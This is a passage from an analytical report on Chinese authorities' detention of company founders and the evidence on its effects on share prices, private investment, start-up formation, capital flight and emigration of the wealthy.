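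A police case of this kind can begin when one local customer or investor complains of losing money. Police use the complaint to claim jurisdiction, travel to the founder's city and bring the founder back. They also freeze the company's bank accounts, often long before a court examines the evidence. Since the company cannot pay wages or suppliers from a frozen account, even an innocent founder may hand over money as "illegal gains" in return for bail. The money goes to the local government, which can return some of it to the police through their budget.

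Police who need money will target a rich company that follows every order from Beijing before a poor one that follows none, so obedience does little to reduce this part of the arbitrary risk in the earlier model.

The Economist found that investigators held more than half of the 39 executives far from headquarters, which suggests this practice but does not prove it. A company that sells across China deals with officials in many provinces, and if its founder bribes one of them, the commission investigating that official may well detain the founder too. Higher authorities also sometimes assign a case to a distant commission so that local officials cannot protect a suspect. The Gansu investigators who detained the head of a Shanghai mushroom company could have had any of these reasons.

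It would be more useful to know how much money the authorities took, whether it exceeded the alleged gains from the crime, and whether they released the founder soon after payment. Company notices rarely include any of this. China Renaissance disclosed its payment in Bao's case, but outsiders could not tell whether the payment was justified.

Leaders in Beijing accept that the problem is real. Besides the ban in the Private Economy Promotion Law, the authorities ran a national campaign in 2025 to correct how officials enforce the law against companies. The CCDI lists the campaign among the year's achievements but does not say how many cross-provincial cases officials dropped or how much money companies got back. In the same report, it promises to deal more thoroughly in 2026 with officials who enforce the law unlawfully outside their own regions or for profit, so it evidently did not think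 one year of the law and the campaign had been enough.

Progress may be slow, because the new rules did not give poor counties another source of income. The authorities who must report abuses sometimes profit from them, and a founder who has just paid to be released may not want to complain. The supervisory commissions do discipline their own staff. In 2025 they opened cases against 4,119 of them and placed 313 in liuzhi, but it is unclear from the work report whether any of these cases concerned the treatment of companies.

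### Deaths in 2025

At least five prominent executives died by suicide in 2025 after the authorities had detained or investigated them, according to Kumar's summary of reporting in The Economist. One was Wang Linpeng, once the richest person in Hubei province. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China also mentions deaths in liuzhi detention and suicides soon after release. In one case, relatives saw injuries on the body that they took as signs of torture.

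Outsiders cannknow how far detention contributed to each death. Some of these executives may also have faced debts, the failure of a company or the prospect of prison. But guards reportedly watch detainees constantly, in windowless rooms where the lights stay on. These conditions could seriously harm someone the authorities later release without charge. The punishment in the earlier model can therefore be far worse than losing a job or a fortune, and it can begin before anyone has established guilt.

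Business failure brings another kind of personal pressure, which affects many more people than liuzhi does. Courts can put people who do not pay their debts on a blacklist that bars them from flights, high-speed trains and expensive hotels. Kumar cites a court database showing that about 200,000 people were added in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 17,400 in all of 2019. Nearly half of the new entries came from business contract disputes. Semafor's *China widens corporate anti-corruption crackdown* (2025) quotes The Economist's view that fear of the blacklist may make companies take fewer risks. The blacklist usually serves creditors rather than any political aim, but a founder whose company is failing may worry about it as much as about investigators.

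### Which motives the evidence can separate

The evidence is strongest for distinguishing ordinary law enforcement from elite politics, because researchers can observe a company's record and its connections before an investigation starts. Griffin and colleagues found that both mattered. The evidence on profit-driven enforcement is much weaker. Researchers could test for it by comparing local governments' finances with the number of outside companies they pursue and the sums they seize, but they would need records of individual cases.

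None of these sources can show how often officials detain founders to control their companies. The CCDI's totals and the stock-exchange notices do not record whether officials had demanded something of the company, and Griffin and colleagues measured corruption, not whether companies obeyed particular orders. Such detentions may be rare, or they may be hidden among the others.

The overall risk for founders of listed companies appears to be closer to the lower of the two values in the earlier model. Even a 9 per cent chance over ten years includes people who broke the law and could have avoided trouble, so the risk of arbitrary detention must be smaller. The risk at unlisted companies, which include most AI start-ups, could be quite different. The CCDI did not name AI as a priority for 2026, but it did name development zones, where many technology companies rent space. Investigators have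 also detained people in related industries, including the chip entrepreneur Yu Faxin.

However, founders act on the risk they perceive. They probably overestimate how much of it is arbitrary, because the motives for detentions are mixed and, as with Bao, founders usually cannot tell why a chairman has disappeared.

Public detentions are a poor way to enforce a specific order when the reason for them is unclear. If officials detained one founder for hiding the results of a safety test, other founders might assume the reason was bribery, a political connection or money, and change nothing about their own tests. Officials can explain the demand to one founder in a private meeting, but to make it clear to the rest, they would have to announce the reason for the detention, and other founders would have to believe them.

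## What happens to share prices, investment and new firms

Shareholders are often the first outsiders to react when police detain a company's founder. In October 2024 police detained Zhang Jian, chairman of the electric-bicycle maker Aima Technology and owner of 68.8 per cent of its shares. On the first trading day after the company announced his detention, its shares fell by the daily limit of 10 per cent before closing down 6.9 per cent, according to Yicai's *Aima’s Shares Sink After Police Detain Chinese E-Bike Maker’s Chairman*. Aima gave no reason for the detention and said its operations would continue largely as before.

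Economists can measure falls in share prices fairly well, along with slower changes in investment and the number of new companies. But few of their studies examine the detention of business leaders. Most examine campaigns against corrupt officials or new rules for companies, which may worry founders for quite different reasons.

### Detention and the share price

*The effect of controlling person's illegalities on stock price returns* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) examines 31 companies listed on the mainland exchanges that announced the criminal detention of their controlling person between 2007 and 2019. The controlling person is whoever ultimately directs a company, with or without a formal post. The paper uses an event study, which measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around an announcement.

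To find the expected path, they looked at how each share had moved with the market over 150 earlier trading days. This gives a formula:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on days when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and the market falls by 2 per cent on the day of the announcement. The share's normal return that day is −2.4 per cent, so if it falls by 8 per cent, its abnormal return is −5.6 per cent. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies cancels out much of the unrelated news about each one.

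By this method, the average abnormal return was −5.5 per cent on the day of the announcement, and the shares lost about as much again over the next three trading days. Xiao and colleagues prefer a second estimate, which uses a neural network to predict the normal return. It shows a larger fall of 6.7 per cent on the first day and no clear change afterwards, so they conclude that the market reacts for only one day and attribute the later falls in the first estimate to other news.

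The simpler estimate looks more trustworthy. On the three days before the announcement, the network's abnormal returns varied roughly three times as much from company to company as the formula's. By the third day after it, the standard deviation of the network's estimates was 20 percentage points, although these shares could not move by more than 10 per cent a day. A network trained on only 150 days of data can fit the past closely and still predict badly. The daily limit could also explain the later falls, because a share that drops by 10 per cent on the first day may have further to fall on the second.

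The sample has only 31 announcements, 13 of them from 2019. It leaves out eight companies that the exchanges had already marked as financially troubled. The search relied on words for arrest or detention, so it would have missed vaguer notices saying that a chairman was "cooperating" with an investigation.

Even so, the fall is large compared with those in earlier Chinese studies that Xiao and colleagues review. Crimes by other senior executives lowered share prices by 1 to 2 per cent, and announcements of regulatory investigations into the company itself lowered them by about 6 to 8 per cent. Investors seem to consider a controlling owner's detention almost as serious as an investigation into the company.

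A fall in a company's share price does not show that it obeyed officials. Investors sell when they expect lower profits or more risk, and a detention can bring both whether or not the founder complies. The price might even fall because the company obeyed, if officials used the detention to make it give up a profitable business. Investors may also be reacting to the alleged crime. Nine of the 34 charges in the sample were for offences such as insider trading, market manipulation and illegal disclosure, which suggest that the company's published figures may be unreliable.

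The loss makes detention more frightening for a founder whose fortune is in the company's shares. In the earlier model, it raises the cost of punishment, *L*, but does not help officials notice disobedience.

### Police whom local courts cannot restrain

Founders who have never been detained may still change their plans if they think the police can do as they like. Economists can test this using a reform of the 2000s, when many Chinese cities made their police chief head of the Party committee that supervises local judges and prosecutors. This left the courts less able to check the police. Zhou Yongkang, then minister of public security, promoted the change. Fewer than 8 per cent of cities had combined the two posts before 2002, compared with 42 per cent in 2011. The share fell after Zhou retired in 2012.

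Miao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Does Political Power Concentration Kill Private Investment?*, used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. If, for example, investment grew by 2 per cent in cities that combined the posts and by 12 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of the reform would be a ten-point reduction in investment growth. This estimate is reasonable only if investment would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

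Police in the cities that combined the posts issued about 25 per cent more fines to businesses, suspended more businesses and revoked more licences. Some of this could have been better law enforcement, but businesses from these cities won more often than those from other cities when they appealed to a higher court outside the police chief's control.

Private listed companies in these cities cut investment by 10.2 per cent and spending on research and development by 9.5 per cent. The most profitable companies cut the most, while the least profitable hardly changed their spending. We would expect this if owners feared profit-driven enforcement, which tends to target rich companies. Companies short of cash did not cut much more than the rest, so the cost of the fines themselves is probably not the main explanation.

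Investment also fell, by about 9 per cent, at companies elsewhere in the same province as a city with combined posts. It rose by nearly 8 per cent at companies that shared a major shareholder with firms in such cities, which suggests that some owners moved their money to safer parts of China.

The estimated fall in total investment is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost zero to nearly 20 per cent. Miao and colleagues also counted fines and closures, not detentions. They mention that police in Chongqing arrested more than 1,000 entrepreneurs during an anti-mafia campaign, but do not estimate the effect of those arrests separately. Their study is still the best evidence here on the arbitrary risk in the earlier model, because it follows companies that had reason to fear the police whether or not they had broken the law.

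The Property Law of 2007, by contrast, reduced the risk that local governments would seize private assets. Dong and Huang found that companies that had been poorly protected before the law invested significantly more after it.

### Crackdowns on corrupt officials

Economists disagree about how a campaign against corrupt officials should affect business. If officials mostly extort money, companies gain when officials are afraid to ask for it. If companies pay bribes to get round slow or hostile rules, a crackdown makes it harder for them to get things done. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Equilibrium Consequences of Corruption on Firms*, add that officials partly choose how much red tape there is, because companies will pay them to avoid it. If taking bribes becomes too dangerous, officials may simplify the rules.

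The clearest evidence of harm comes from Heilongjiang, a province in China's north-eastern rust belt. In April 2000, a bath-house manager there attacked police investigating suspected prostitution and shot one of them with a police gun. Investigators followed a chain of bribes from the manager to a banker, then to a drug-company manager and a city Party secretary. In February 2004 they arrested Han Guizhi, a provincial leader who had been selling government jobs. Ten of the province's 14 prefectures lost their mayor or Party secretary. The case is useful because the crackdown began by accident rather than in response to the local economy.

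Chen, Jin and Xu (2020), in *Is a Corruption Crackdown Really Good for the Economy?*, compared manufacturers in Heilongjiang with those in 19 other inland provinces from 1999 to 2007. After Heilongjiang's corruption crackdown, output per worker (measured as value added) fell by about 20 per cent at existing private firms and 28 per cent at foreign ones, relative to the other provinces. State-owned firms showed no clear change. The rate at which new firms appeared fell by three percentage points, from an average of about 19 per cent, and by seven points among private firms.

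Private firms seem to have suffered because they lost access to officials. They had more trouble getting long-term loans, and city governments became less willing to sell them cheap industrial land. The damage was mostly to private firms whose managers had personal connections to the government, while unconnected private firms did about as well as state-owned ones. If a general fear of arrest had been the main cause, the unconnected firms should have suffered too.

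Only one province was affected, so anything else that happened in Heilongjiang after 2004 could distort the result. Chen and colleagues partly address this by showing that the pattern also holds within the province when they measure the crackdown by the number of officials arrested in each prefecture.

*The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Chen and Zhong, 2017) found smaller effects from Xi's campaign, using the dates on which inspectors visited different counties. After a visit, the registered capital of new businesses fell by 0.9 per cent, mostly in industries prone to corruption, such as construction. Land sold by local governments became 3.9 per cent more expensive and people bought 3.4 per cent fewer cars. These effects lasted at least a year.

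Inspections of large state-owned groups had a much bigger effect on investment. Megginson, Wang and Xia studied data from 2007 to 2017 on listed companies controlled by these groups and found that the companies cut investment by 26.7 per cent after an inspection. Research spending, patents and profits also fell. The inspectors mainly read documents, but 56 per cent of the cases that followed concerned investment, which gave managers a reason to avoid big decisions. Some of the cancelled projects may have been wasteful or corrupt, but if most had been, we would expect profits to rise.

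This is strong evidence that fear can make managers passive, but it may not apply to founders. Managers of state-owned companies own few shares and gain little from a successful risk, so they give up much less than a founder does by holding back.

Three studies of the same national campaign found benefits. Ding and colleagues examined the share prices of 2,258 companies around 17 May 2013, when the CCDI announced the first round of provincial inspections. Over 11 days, the average abnormal return was 2.8 per cent. Private companies, small companies and those without political connections gained more, while makers of luxury goods, which people often give to officials, gained less. In later years, more new companies entered the industries whose shares had gained most.

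Ding and colleagues are more convincing about which companies gained than about the market as a whole, because they had no unaffected group of companies for comparison. They estimated each share's normal return from an average of the same companies' shares. They report similar results with other benchmarks, but these also consisted of Chinese shares affected by the same announcement.

In *The Externalities of Corruption*, Giannetti, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied how listed and unlisted companies fared after the anti-corruption campaign began. They assumed that corruption had been worst in the industries and provinces where companies spent most on entertainment, a category in Chinese accounts that often hides bribes. Once the campaign started, companies there grew their sales and productivity faster than others and borrowed more cheaply. Small and young firms had the largest gains in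 profitability and productivity. The comparison would not detect a fear that affected all companies equally, because it measures only the difference between more and less corrupt surroundings.

Kong and Qin (2021), in *China's Anticorruption Campaign and Entrepreneurship*, used differences in the timing of anti-corruption investigations across China and found a sizeable increase in entrepreneurship. The increase was greater where courts reached verdicts soon after an investigation, possibly because local businesses learned sooner what the case was about and that it was over. The main risk with this design is that investigators may have chosen places where business was already changing for other reasons.

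| Study | Who was at risk | Compared with | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Officials in one province | Firms in 19 other inland provinces | Worse for private and foreign firms |
| Chen and Zhong | Officials in inspected counties | Counties without a visit at that time | Slightly fewer resources in new firms |
| Megginson and colleagues | Managers of state-owned groups | State-controlled firms inspected at other times | Much less investment |
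| Ding and colleagues | Officials nationwide | Share prices predicted from the wider market | Better, especially for small private firms |
| Giannetti and colleagues | Officials nationwide | Firms in less corrupt surroundings | Better, especially for small and young firms |
| Kong and Qin | Officials under investigation | Places without an investigation at that time | More entrepreneurship |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in whom investigators targeted. Megginson and colleagues studied the only campaign in the table aimed at people who ran companies, and they found the largest fall in investment. The other five studies covered investigations aimed mainly at officials, so a company could gain or lose depending on whether those officials had been helping it or taking its money.

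Connected private firms lost most in Heilongjiang, and unconnected ones gained most in the 2013 study. Both results make sense if the campaigns destroyed connections. But private firms as a group did badly in Heilongjiang and well in 2013. One reason may be that Heilongjiang's markets for land and credit were poorly developed, so private firms there depended more on officials. Ding and colleagues found that the advantage of private over state-owned companies was smaller in provinces with such markets.

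The length of time studied does not fully explain the different results. A county's officials may stop approving projects for months after inspectors arrive, even if a cleaner government helps business later, but private firms in Heilongjiang had still not recovered three years after Han's arrest. It may matter more that the 2013 campaign covered the whole country and looked likely to last, which gave officials more reason to change how they worked.

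Chen and Zhong's findings are harder to reconcile with Kong and Qin's, because both papers used the timing of local anti-corruption work during the same campaign. Registered capital depends heavily on a few large companies, so it could fall slightly while many small businesses opened. This is a guess, but it would fit Chen and Zhong's finding that the fall was concentrated in industries such as construction.

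### The 2021 rules for internet platforms

On 7 February 2021, China introduced antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that restricted practices such as forcing merchants to use only one platform. Enforcement concentrated on a few large companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. One aim of such rules is to make room for new competitors.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, found the opposite. It compared 41 industries where the big platforms had been active with 127 where they had not, from 2020 to 2022. After the guidelines took effect, the number of investments each month fell by 22.66 per cent in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 per cent. Early funding fell most, and founders who still started companies tended to avoid business models like the platforms'. Rong and colleagues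 think investors became cautious because they could not tell which business models regulators would accept. They found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad instead.

This study measures what happened when the state regulated companies while also putting pressure on founders, so the two effects cannot be separated. Regulators had halted Ant's listing three months before the guidelines took effect, and Jack Ma had only just reappeared. The founders of Pinduoduo and ByteDance gave up their posts later in 2021. An investor who stopped funding e-commerce start-ups that spring might have been worried about the new rules, what had happened to Ma, or both.

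Pressure on founders could make the estimate of the guidelines' effect either too high or too low. If Ma's treatment worried people mainly in industries close to the platforms, the study attributes some of the effect of that worry to the guidelines. If it worried founders in every industry equally, the comparison removes that effect, and total investment fell more than the study suggests. The period before the guidelines also includes the months after the halted listing, so the baseline may already have been depressed.

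Regulation can reduce investment and company value without any pressure on founders. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found a sizeable fall in venture investment after China passed the law in 2016 and began enforcing it in 2017, years before Ma's speech. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues) found that the launch of an antitrust investigation in China significantly lowered the value of the platform concerned. Regulation could therefore have caused much of the fall in 2021, though fear of detention may have added to it.

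Researchers could compare start-ups linked to Alibaba with those linked to Tencent to help separate the effect of Ma's treatment from that of the guidelines. The guidelines applied to both companies, but Tencent's founder kept his posts while Ma disappeared from public view. If investment fell much more in the Alibaba-linked start-ups, Ma's treatment would be a more likely cause, though Alibaba's record fine could also explain some of the difference.

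### From investment to obedience

In these studies, investment fell when the people making the decisions could be punished for them, when the police faced little restraint, and when investors could not tell what the rules would allow. It often rose when the people in danger were officials who had been demanding bribes. Founders who think detention is arbitrary face the first set of conditions, so we should expect them to invest less. How much less is uncertain, because none of the studies measured investment after private founders were detained.

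Lower investment harms the state, and it is little evidence of whether founders follow orders. The closest study of that question concerns loan guarantees, in which a listed company promises to repay another company's debt if it defaults. Controlling shareholders can use guarantees to shift losses onto small investors. In *Punish One, Teach A Hundred*, D'Acunto, Weber and Xie (2022) examined how other companies behaved after regulators first punished a local state-owned company for fraudulent guarantees.

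Other state-owned companies in the same area cut their guarantees by an amount equal to 2.4 per cent of their assets. Chief executives with many years left in their careers cut more than those close to retirement. The businesses that used to receive guarantees also borrowed less from outside lenders, which shows that the companies had not merely stopped reporting the guarantees.

Punishing one company can change what others do, even when the change costs them something. But the penalties were mild. In one case, regulators fined a liquor company 400,000 yuan and its chairman 50,000 yuan. Everyone also knew what conduct had been punished, which is rarely true when a founder disappears. Private companies in the same area barely reacted, perhaps because they saw little connection between a case against a state-owned company and their own risk.

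Nobody has published a comparable study of what happens after officials detain a private founder. Such a study would have to compare companies that received the same order, some whose founders were detained and some whose founders were not. It would require evidence of compliance that is independent of the companies. It would also have to correct for officials being more likely to detain founders who are already resisting, which would make detention look less effective than it is.

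The small number of cases is another obstacle. If 60 per cent of companies obeyed an order without a detention and 80 per cent obeyed after one, researchers would need about 80 companies in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Xiao and colleagues found only 41 detentions of controlling persons in 13 years of company announcements. They recorded the alleged crimes, but not any demands officials had made beforehand. Officials seldom publish such demands, so a list would probably have to come from leaked documents or former employees.

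## What business owners say, and whether people and money leave

If detentions make founders want to leave China, some should say so, and people and money should leave. Regular surveys of Chinese business confidence don't settle whether this is happening, because they mostly cover sales, costs and finance. An owner who plans to invest less could be worried about sales or about being detained. Most of what outsiders know about owners' fears comes from interviews, and most of those are anonymous.

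KrASIA's *China’s “entrepreneurship for everyone” era ends as state sets agenda*, a Nikkei Asia report from late 2024, describes a founder who had raised millions of dollars in venture capital but no longer sold anything in China, partly because of fear that local authorities would impose arbitrary fines. Fortune (2024) repeated anonymous comments that the Financial Times had collected, including a Beijing executive's view that the entrepreneurial spirit "is dead". Fred Hu, a prominent investor, was unusual in speaking under his own name. He told a Bloomberg forum that he had not seen such insecurity among entrepreneurs since 1978, according to Williams's *Why billionaires are fleeing China*.

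These interviews show that some owners are afraid, but not how many. Reporters covering a slump tend to meet the people it has hurt, while the owners with most to fear may refuse to talk. A survey of randomly chosen owners would also reach those the slump has not hurt, but people who think officials might see their answers will still be careful about what they say.

A list experiment is one way to estimate how many owners worry about detention without asking any of them to admit it. Half the owners see a list of four ordinary worries, such as rent and wages, and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus detention. If the first group averages 2.0 worries and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of owners worry about detention. Nobody appears to have published such a survey of Chinese founders.

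### What fund managers think of state money

The closest substitute is an experiment on whether private fund managers want the state as an investor. These managers raise money from outside investors to buy stakes in young companies. The state is the majority owner of about half the investors in Chinese funds, so managers often have to decide whether to take its money.

Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, surveyed fund management firms through Zero2IPO, a company that sells data and makes introductions in the industry. Zero2IPO sent the survey to 1,600 firms in late 2019, and 688 replied. Each respondent read 20 invented profiles of investors and rated from 1 to 10 how much they would like to work with each one. A computer assembled the profiles at random from phrases typical of real ones, covering the investor's size, location, industry and any ties to the government.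 This isolated the effect of government ties because, unlike in real life, state-linked investors in the profiles were no larger or smaller on average than the others.

The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors of the kind they preferred. They were also told to assume that every investor was already interested, so that they would not rate one lower just because they expected a refusal.

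| Managers and investors compared | Effect of government ties on the rating |
|---|---|
| All managers, any government ties | −0.114 |
| Private managers only | −0.173 |
| Managers with government owners | No clear effect |
| All managers, ties to central government | −0.327 |
| All managers, ties to a provincial government | −0.112 |
| All managers, ties to a local government | No clear effect |

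The average rating was about 6.4, so the aversion was small for most managers. It was greatest among the private firms with the best investment record. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a state-linked investor. They compared the 0.114 points that managers deducted for a state link with the 0.147 points that managers added for an investor with at least 1 billion yuan in such funds. The dollar figure depends heavily on that comparison, so it is less reliable than the direction of the result.

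To find out why managers disliked state money, Colonnelli and colleagues surveyed 361 of the same firms again in late 2021. To make criticism safer, they asked managers what a typical firm would think, not what they thought themselves, and had them list the advantages of state investors before suggesting "improvements". The most common complaint was interference in investment decisions, and the firms that chose it had also shown the strongest dislike of state investors in 2019. Managers who had worked for the state or taken its money disliked state investors about as much as the rest did, which suggests that the dislike didn't come from knowing less about state investors than about private ones.

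Interference here means, for example, an official who wants a fund to back a local factory instead of a risky software company, not detention. If managers had answered out of fear of the police, they should have avoided local governments most, since these are the main source of profit-driven enforcement. They were neutral about local governments, probably because local officials can help with permits and taxes. The main experiment also took place a year before Jack Ma's speech. It shows that successful private managers will pay to keep the state out of their decisions, but it cannot show how much more they would pay to stay out of custody.

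State ties also had some appeal. In a parallel survey, 312 investors rated invented fund managers and gave those who already had state investors 0.65 points more.

### How economists estimate capital flight

People who move money around official limits do not report it, so economists look for gaps in the balance of payments, the record of a country's dealings with the rest of the world. The current account covers trade, services and income. The capital and financial account covers purchases and sales of assets, such as shares, loans and companies. In principle the two cancel out, because a country that earns more abroad than it spends must acquire foreign assets or pay off foreign debts. In practice the records are incomplete, and statisticians add a balancing item:

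current account + capital and financial account + errors and omissions = 0

Suppose an exporter earns $100 abroad and hides it in a relative's bank account there. The trade records include the $100, but the foreign asset goes unrecorded, so errors and omissions come to −$100. A large negative figure year after year suggests that money is leaving the country unrecorded.

China's official figures no longer show unrecorded money leaving the country. For 2025, SAFE (2026), the foreign exchange regulator, reported a current account surplus of $735.0 billion and a capital and financial account deficit of $773.5 billion. Errors and omissions were therefore +$38.5 billion, which, if anything, suggests unrecorded money coming in. SAFE's totals for the first quarter of 2026 also imply a small positive figure of about 27 billion yuan.

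These figures depend on how SAFE measures trade. It adopted a new method in 2022, and since then the goods surplus it reports has been well below the Chinese customs figure. Setser and Peters (2026), in *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, put the gap at roughly $260 billion in 2023, $184 billion in 2024 and $150 billion in 2025. If the customs figure for 2025 is right and everything else stays the same, errors and omissions would change from +$38.5 billion to about −$110 billion, which would again suggest that unrecorded money is leaving China.

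Economists disagree about which figure to trust. Chang Ma and Shang-Jin Wei argue that customs data overstate the surplus, because some exporters inflate their sales to claim tax refunds and some importers understate purchases to avoid tariffs. SAFE says its method deals better with goods made in China under contract for foreign companies. Setser and Peters suspect that SAFE adjusts the trade figure partly to keep the reported errors small. To test the fraud explanation, they compared China's record of exports to the United States with the American record of imports from China. Over 2018 to 2024 the totals differed by only 1.3 per cent, too little for fraud on the scale that explanation requires, although the gap reversed sharply in 2020, which the totals don't show.

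Comparing trading partners' records can also reveal capital flight disguised as trade. A Chinese importer who pays a relative's company in Singapore $1.5 million for machines worth $1 million has moved $500,000 abroad, and Singapore's records may show the lower price.

Capital flight may also be recorded as travel spending, because a tourist can use a bank card abroad to pay for an insurance policy or a deposit on a flat. Miao (2026), in *Where is China's trillion-dollar trade surplus going?*, reports nearly $199 billion of spending on foreign tourism in 2025. An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post thought China's deficit in services might include capital flight. But many Chinese people do travel, so to detect capital flight a researcher would have to compare the spending with the number of trips and their likely cost.

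The best-known estimate of illegal outflows, from the Wall Street Journal, is $254 billion in the year to June 2024, according to The Standard's *US254b illegally flows out of China*. Sarawak Tribune's *China’s billion-dollar exodus*, a column that repeats the Journal's figures, explains that the estimate adjusts official data to approximate the method used before 2022. The same approach gave more than $370 billion for the year to September 2022, when many cities were under lockdown.

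Much larger figures also circulate, and they usually include legal investment. Brookings' *China's Achilles' heel* (2024) adds together portfolio investment (mainly shares and bonds), other investment (mainly loans and deposits), and errors and omissions. The same sum for 2025 gives a net outflow of about $680 billion. In *Why China's savers want out*, Browne (2026) says up to $1 trillion is thought to have left that year, but does not explain the calculation.

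| Measure | Period | Net outflow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal's estimate | Year to June 2024 | Up to $254 billion | Depends on reconstructing the old trade figures |
| Official errors and omissions | 2025 | None | Depends on SAFE's new trade figures |
| Errors and omissions with the customs surplus | 2025 | About $110 billion | Assumes that customs is right |
| Brookings' definition | 2025 | About $680 billion | Includes legal investment and state banks |
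| Figure given by Browne | 2025 | Up to $1 trillion | No published calculation |

SAFE's monthly figures can show a net inflow even when substantial savings are leaving China, because they include payments for exports, which are very large. In September 2026, companies and individuals brought in $40.7 billion more than they sent out, according to Xinhua's *China's cross-border capital inflows ease to 40.7 bln USD in September* (2026).

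### Why the money leaves

Legal investment made up most of the recorded outflow in 2025. *China's current account surplus hit an all-time high last year* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, shows that Chinese investors bought $360 billion of foreign shares and bonds. Foreigners also withdrew $65 billion from Chinese shares and bonds, but this was unrelated to Chinese founders' fears.

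Miao, a former chief economist at SAFE, argues that investors now want better returns and no longer act out of fear. Much of the money went into Hong Kong shares through Stock Connect, an official trading link, and an owner who wanted to hide money from the state would hardly choose a channel that the state runs. Miao now works for a large investment bank that the state controls and has reason to be reassuring, but the ordinary motives are easy to find:

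- Interest rates are low in China. In November 2023, The Japan Times (2023) reported that people were moving money into American and European accounts that paid more, and SAFE's spokesman gave interest rates as one reason for rising outflows in September 2026.
- Property was the main store of family wealth, and prices have fallen by about 30 per cent from their peak.
- Savers have fled a falling currency before. After the yuan lost 3 per cent in a few days in August 2015, China spent around $1 trillion of its reserves defending it.
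- American restrictions have discouraged US pension funds and universities from financing Chinese start-ups, so less money comes in to offset what leaves.

The currency explains less about 2025, when the yuan was stable and reserves fell by only $47 billion. Setser even thinks China has been holding the yuan down, because export earnings exceed the demand to take money out.

Some of the outflow may be state money. Brookings notes that state banks now acquire foreign assets that once would have gone into official reserves. The official breakdown does not help separate this money from private savings. According to *China’s New and “Improved?” BOP Data* (Setser, 2026), it lists the government's foreign shareholdings as zero, although the sovereign wealth fund alone reported $451 billion of foreign financial assets.

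Fear of the state is also a plausible motive. Browne traces it to 1949, when the Communists seized landlords' property, and says that the rich still fear expropriation despite legal safeguards. The Japan Times (2023) reported in January that the crackdowns on technology, property and private education had "spooked the rich". Immigration consultants told the newspaper that many rich people were looking at homes abroad or firming up plans to emigrate now that pandemic travel limits had ended.

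The timing fits poorly with detention as the main cause of outflows. The number of people placed in liuzhi rose by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the gap between the two trade figures, on which estimates of hidden outflows mostly depend, fell by more than $100 billion. Tighter controls may have kept money in the country even as fear grew. But these totals cover exporters, banks and millions of savers, so even a large movement of founders' money might not show up in them.

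### Departing millionaires

The most quoted estimates of how many leave come from Henley & Partners, a consultancy that helps rich people acquire residence and citizenship abroad. According to Fortune (2023), the firm estimated that China had a net loss of about 10,800 millionaires (people with more than $1 million to invest) in 2022 and forecast a loss of 13,500 for 2023. The forecast for 2024 was 15,200, the highest for any country. For 2025, Haute Living (2026) gives a figure of 16,500 for Britain, "nearly double the outflow from China", which implies roughly 8,000 for China.

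Tax Policy Associates (2025), a British think tank, argued that nobody should treat such figures as evidence. They came from New World Wealth, a one-man firm that said it tracked 150,000 fortunes, including cash, cryptocurrency and debts, which Tax Policy Associates said not even tax authorities could do. The think tank also found that the firm's count of British millionaires was almost twice the official figure, while its count of people worth over $100 million was about 70 per cent too low. The firm used no statistical controls, so nobody could tell whether the people it tracked resembled other millionaires. These checks used British data, and the Chinese figures could be more or less accurate.

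Henley & Partners stopped using New World Wealth in 2026 and published no new forecasts of arrivals and departures that year. Its paper *From Millionaire Migration to Wealth Mobility Intelligence* says that official data are scarce and that people had used the figures to blame migration on single policies. Henley now scores countries on how attractive they are to the rich, and says the scores do not measure migration.

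Even if the estimates are accurate, they are poor evidence that detentions drive people out. The forecast for 2024 was just under 2 per cent of the 780,000 millionaires Henley had counted in China at the end of 2022. The figures roughly halved in 2025, while detentions rose. The figures also include retired people, heirs and senior employees, whom the authorities have little reason to threaten.

### The start-ups that disappeared from a database

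In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that founders had started 51,302 companies in China in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, a fall of 98 per cent. The count for 2024 was by then 260. The numbers came from IT Juzi, a Beijing research firm, and many readers took them as proof that Xi's policies had destroyed Chinese entrepreneurship.

IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, called the figures inaccurate. He said the database includes only selected companies and has trouble recording new ones promptly (Xu, 2024, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*). A company with no website, product or announced funding is hard to find. By 2024, researchers had had six years to find companies founded in 2018 but only months to find those founded in 2023, so the database would show fewer companies for the latest years even if just as many had been founded.

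Li Jinxiang, founder of the data firm Rhino Data, gave very different numbers. About 10 million companies of all kinds registered in 2023, up 48 per cent from 2018. That total must include many small shops and service businesses, so it is weak evidence about technology start-ups. Li's count of companies that received private investment is more useful. It fell 36 per cent over the same five years, to 12,666. Only 30 per cent of those companies disclosed the investment, which would make the decline look worse to anyone relying on public announcements.

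A fall of about a third is serious, and other measures fell too. Venture capital and private equity investment in the first half of 2024 was 38.7 per cent lower than a year earlier. The share of graduates who started a business fell from 2.1 per cent in 2016 to 1.2 per cent in 2021, according to surveys reported by Times Higher Education. That decline, however, began years before regulators stopped Ant's listing.

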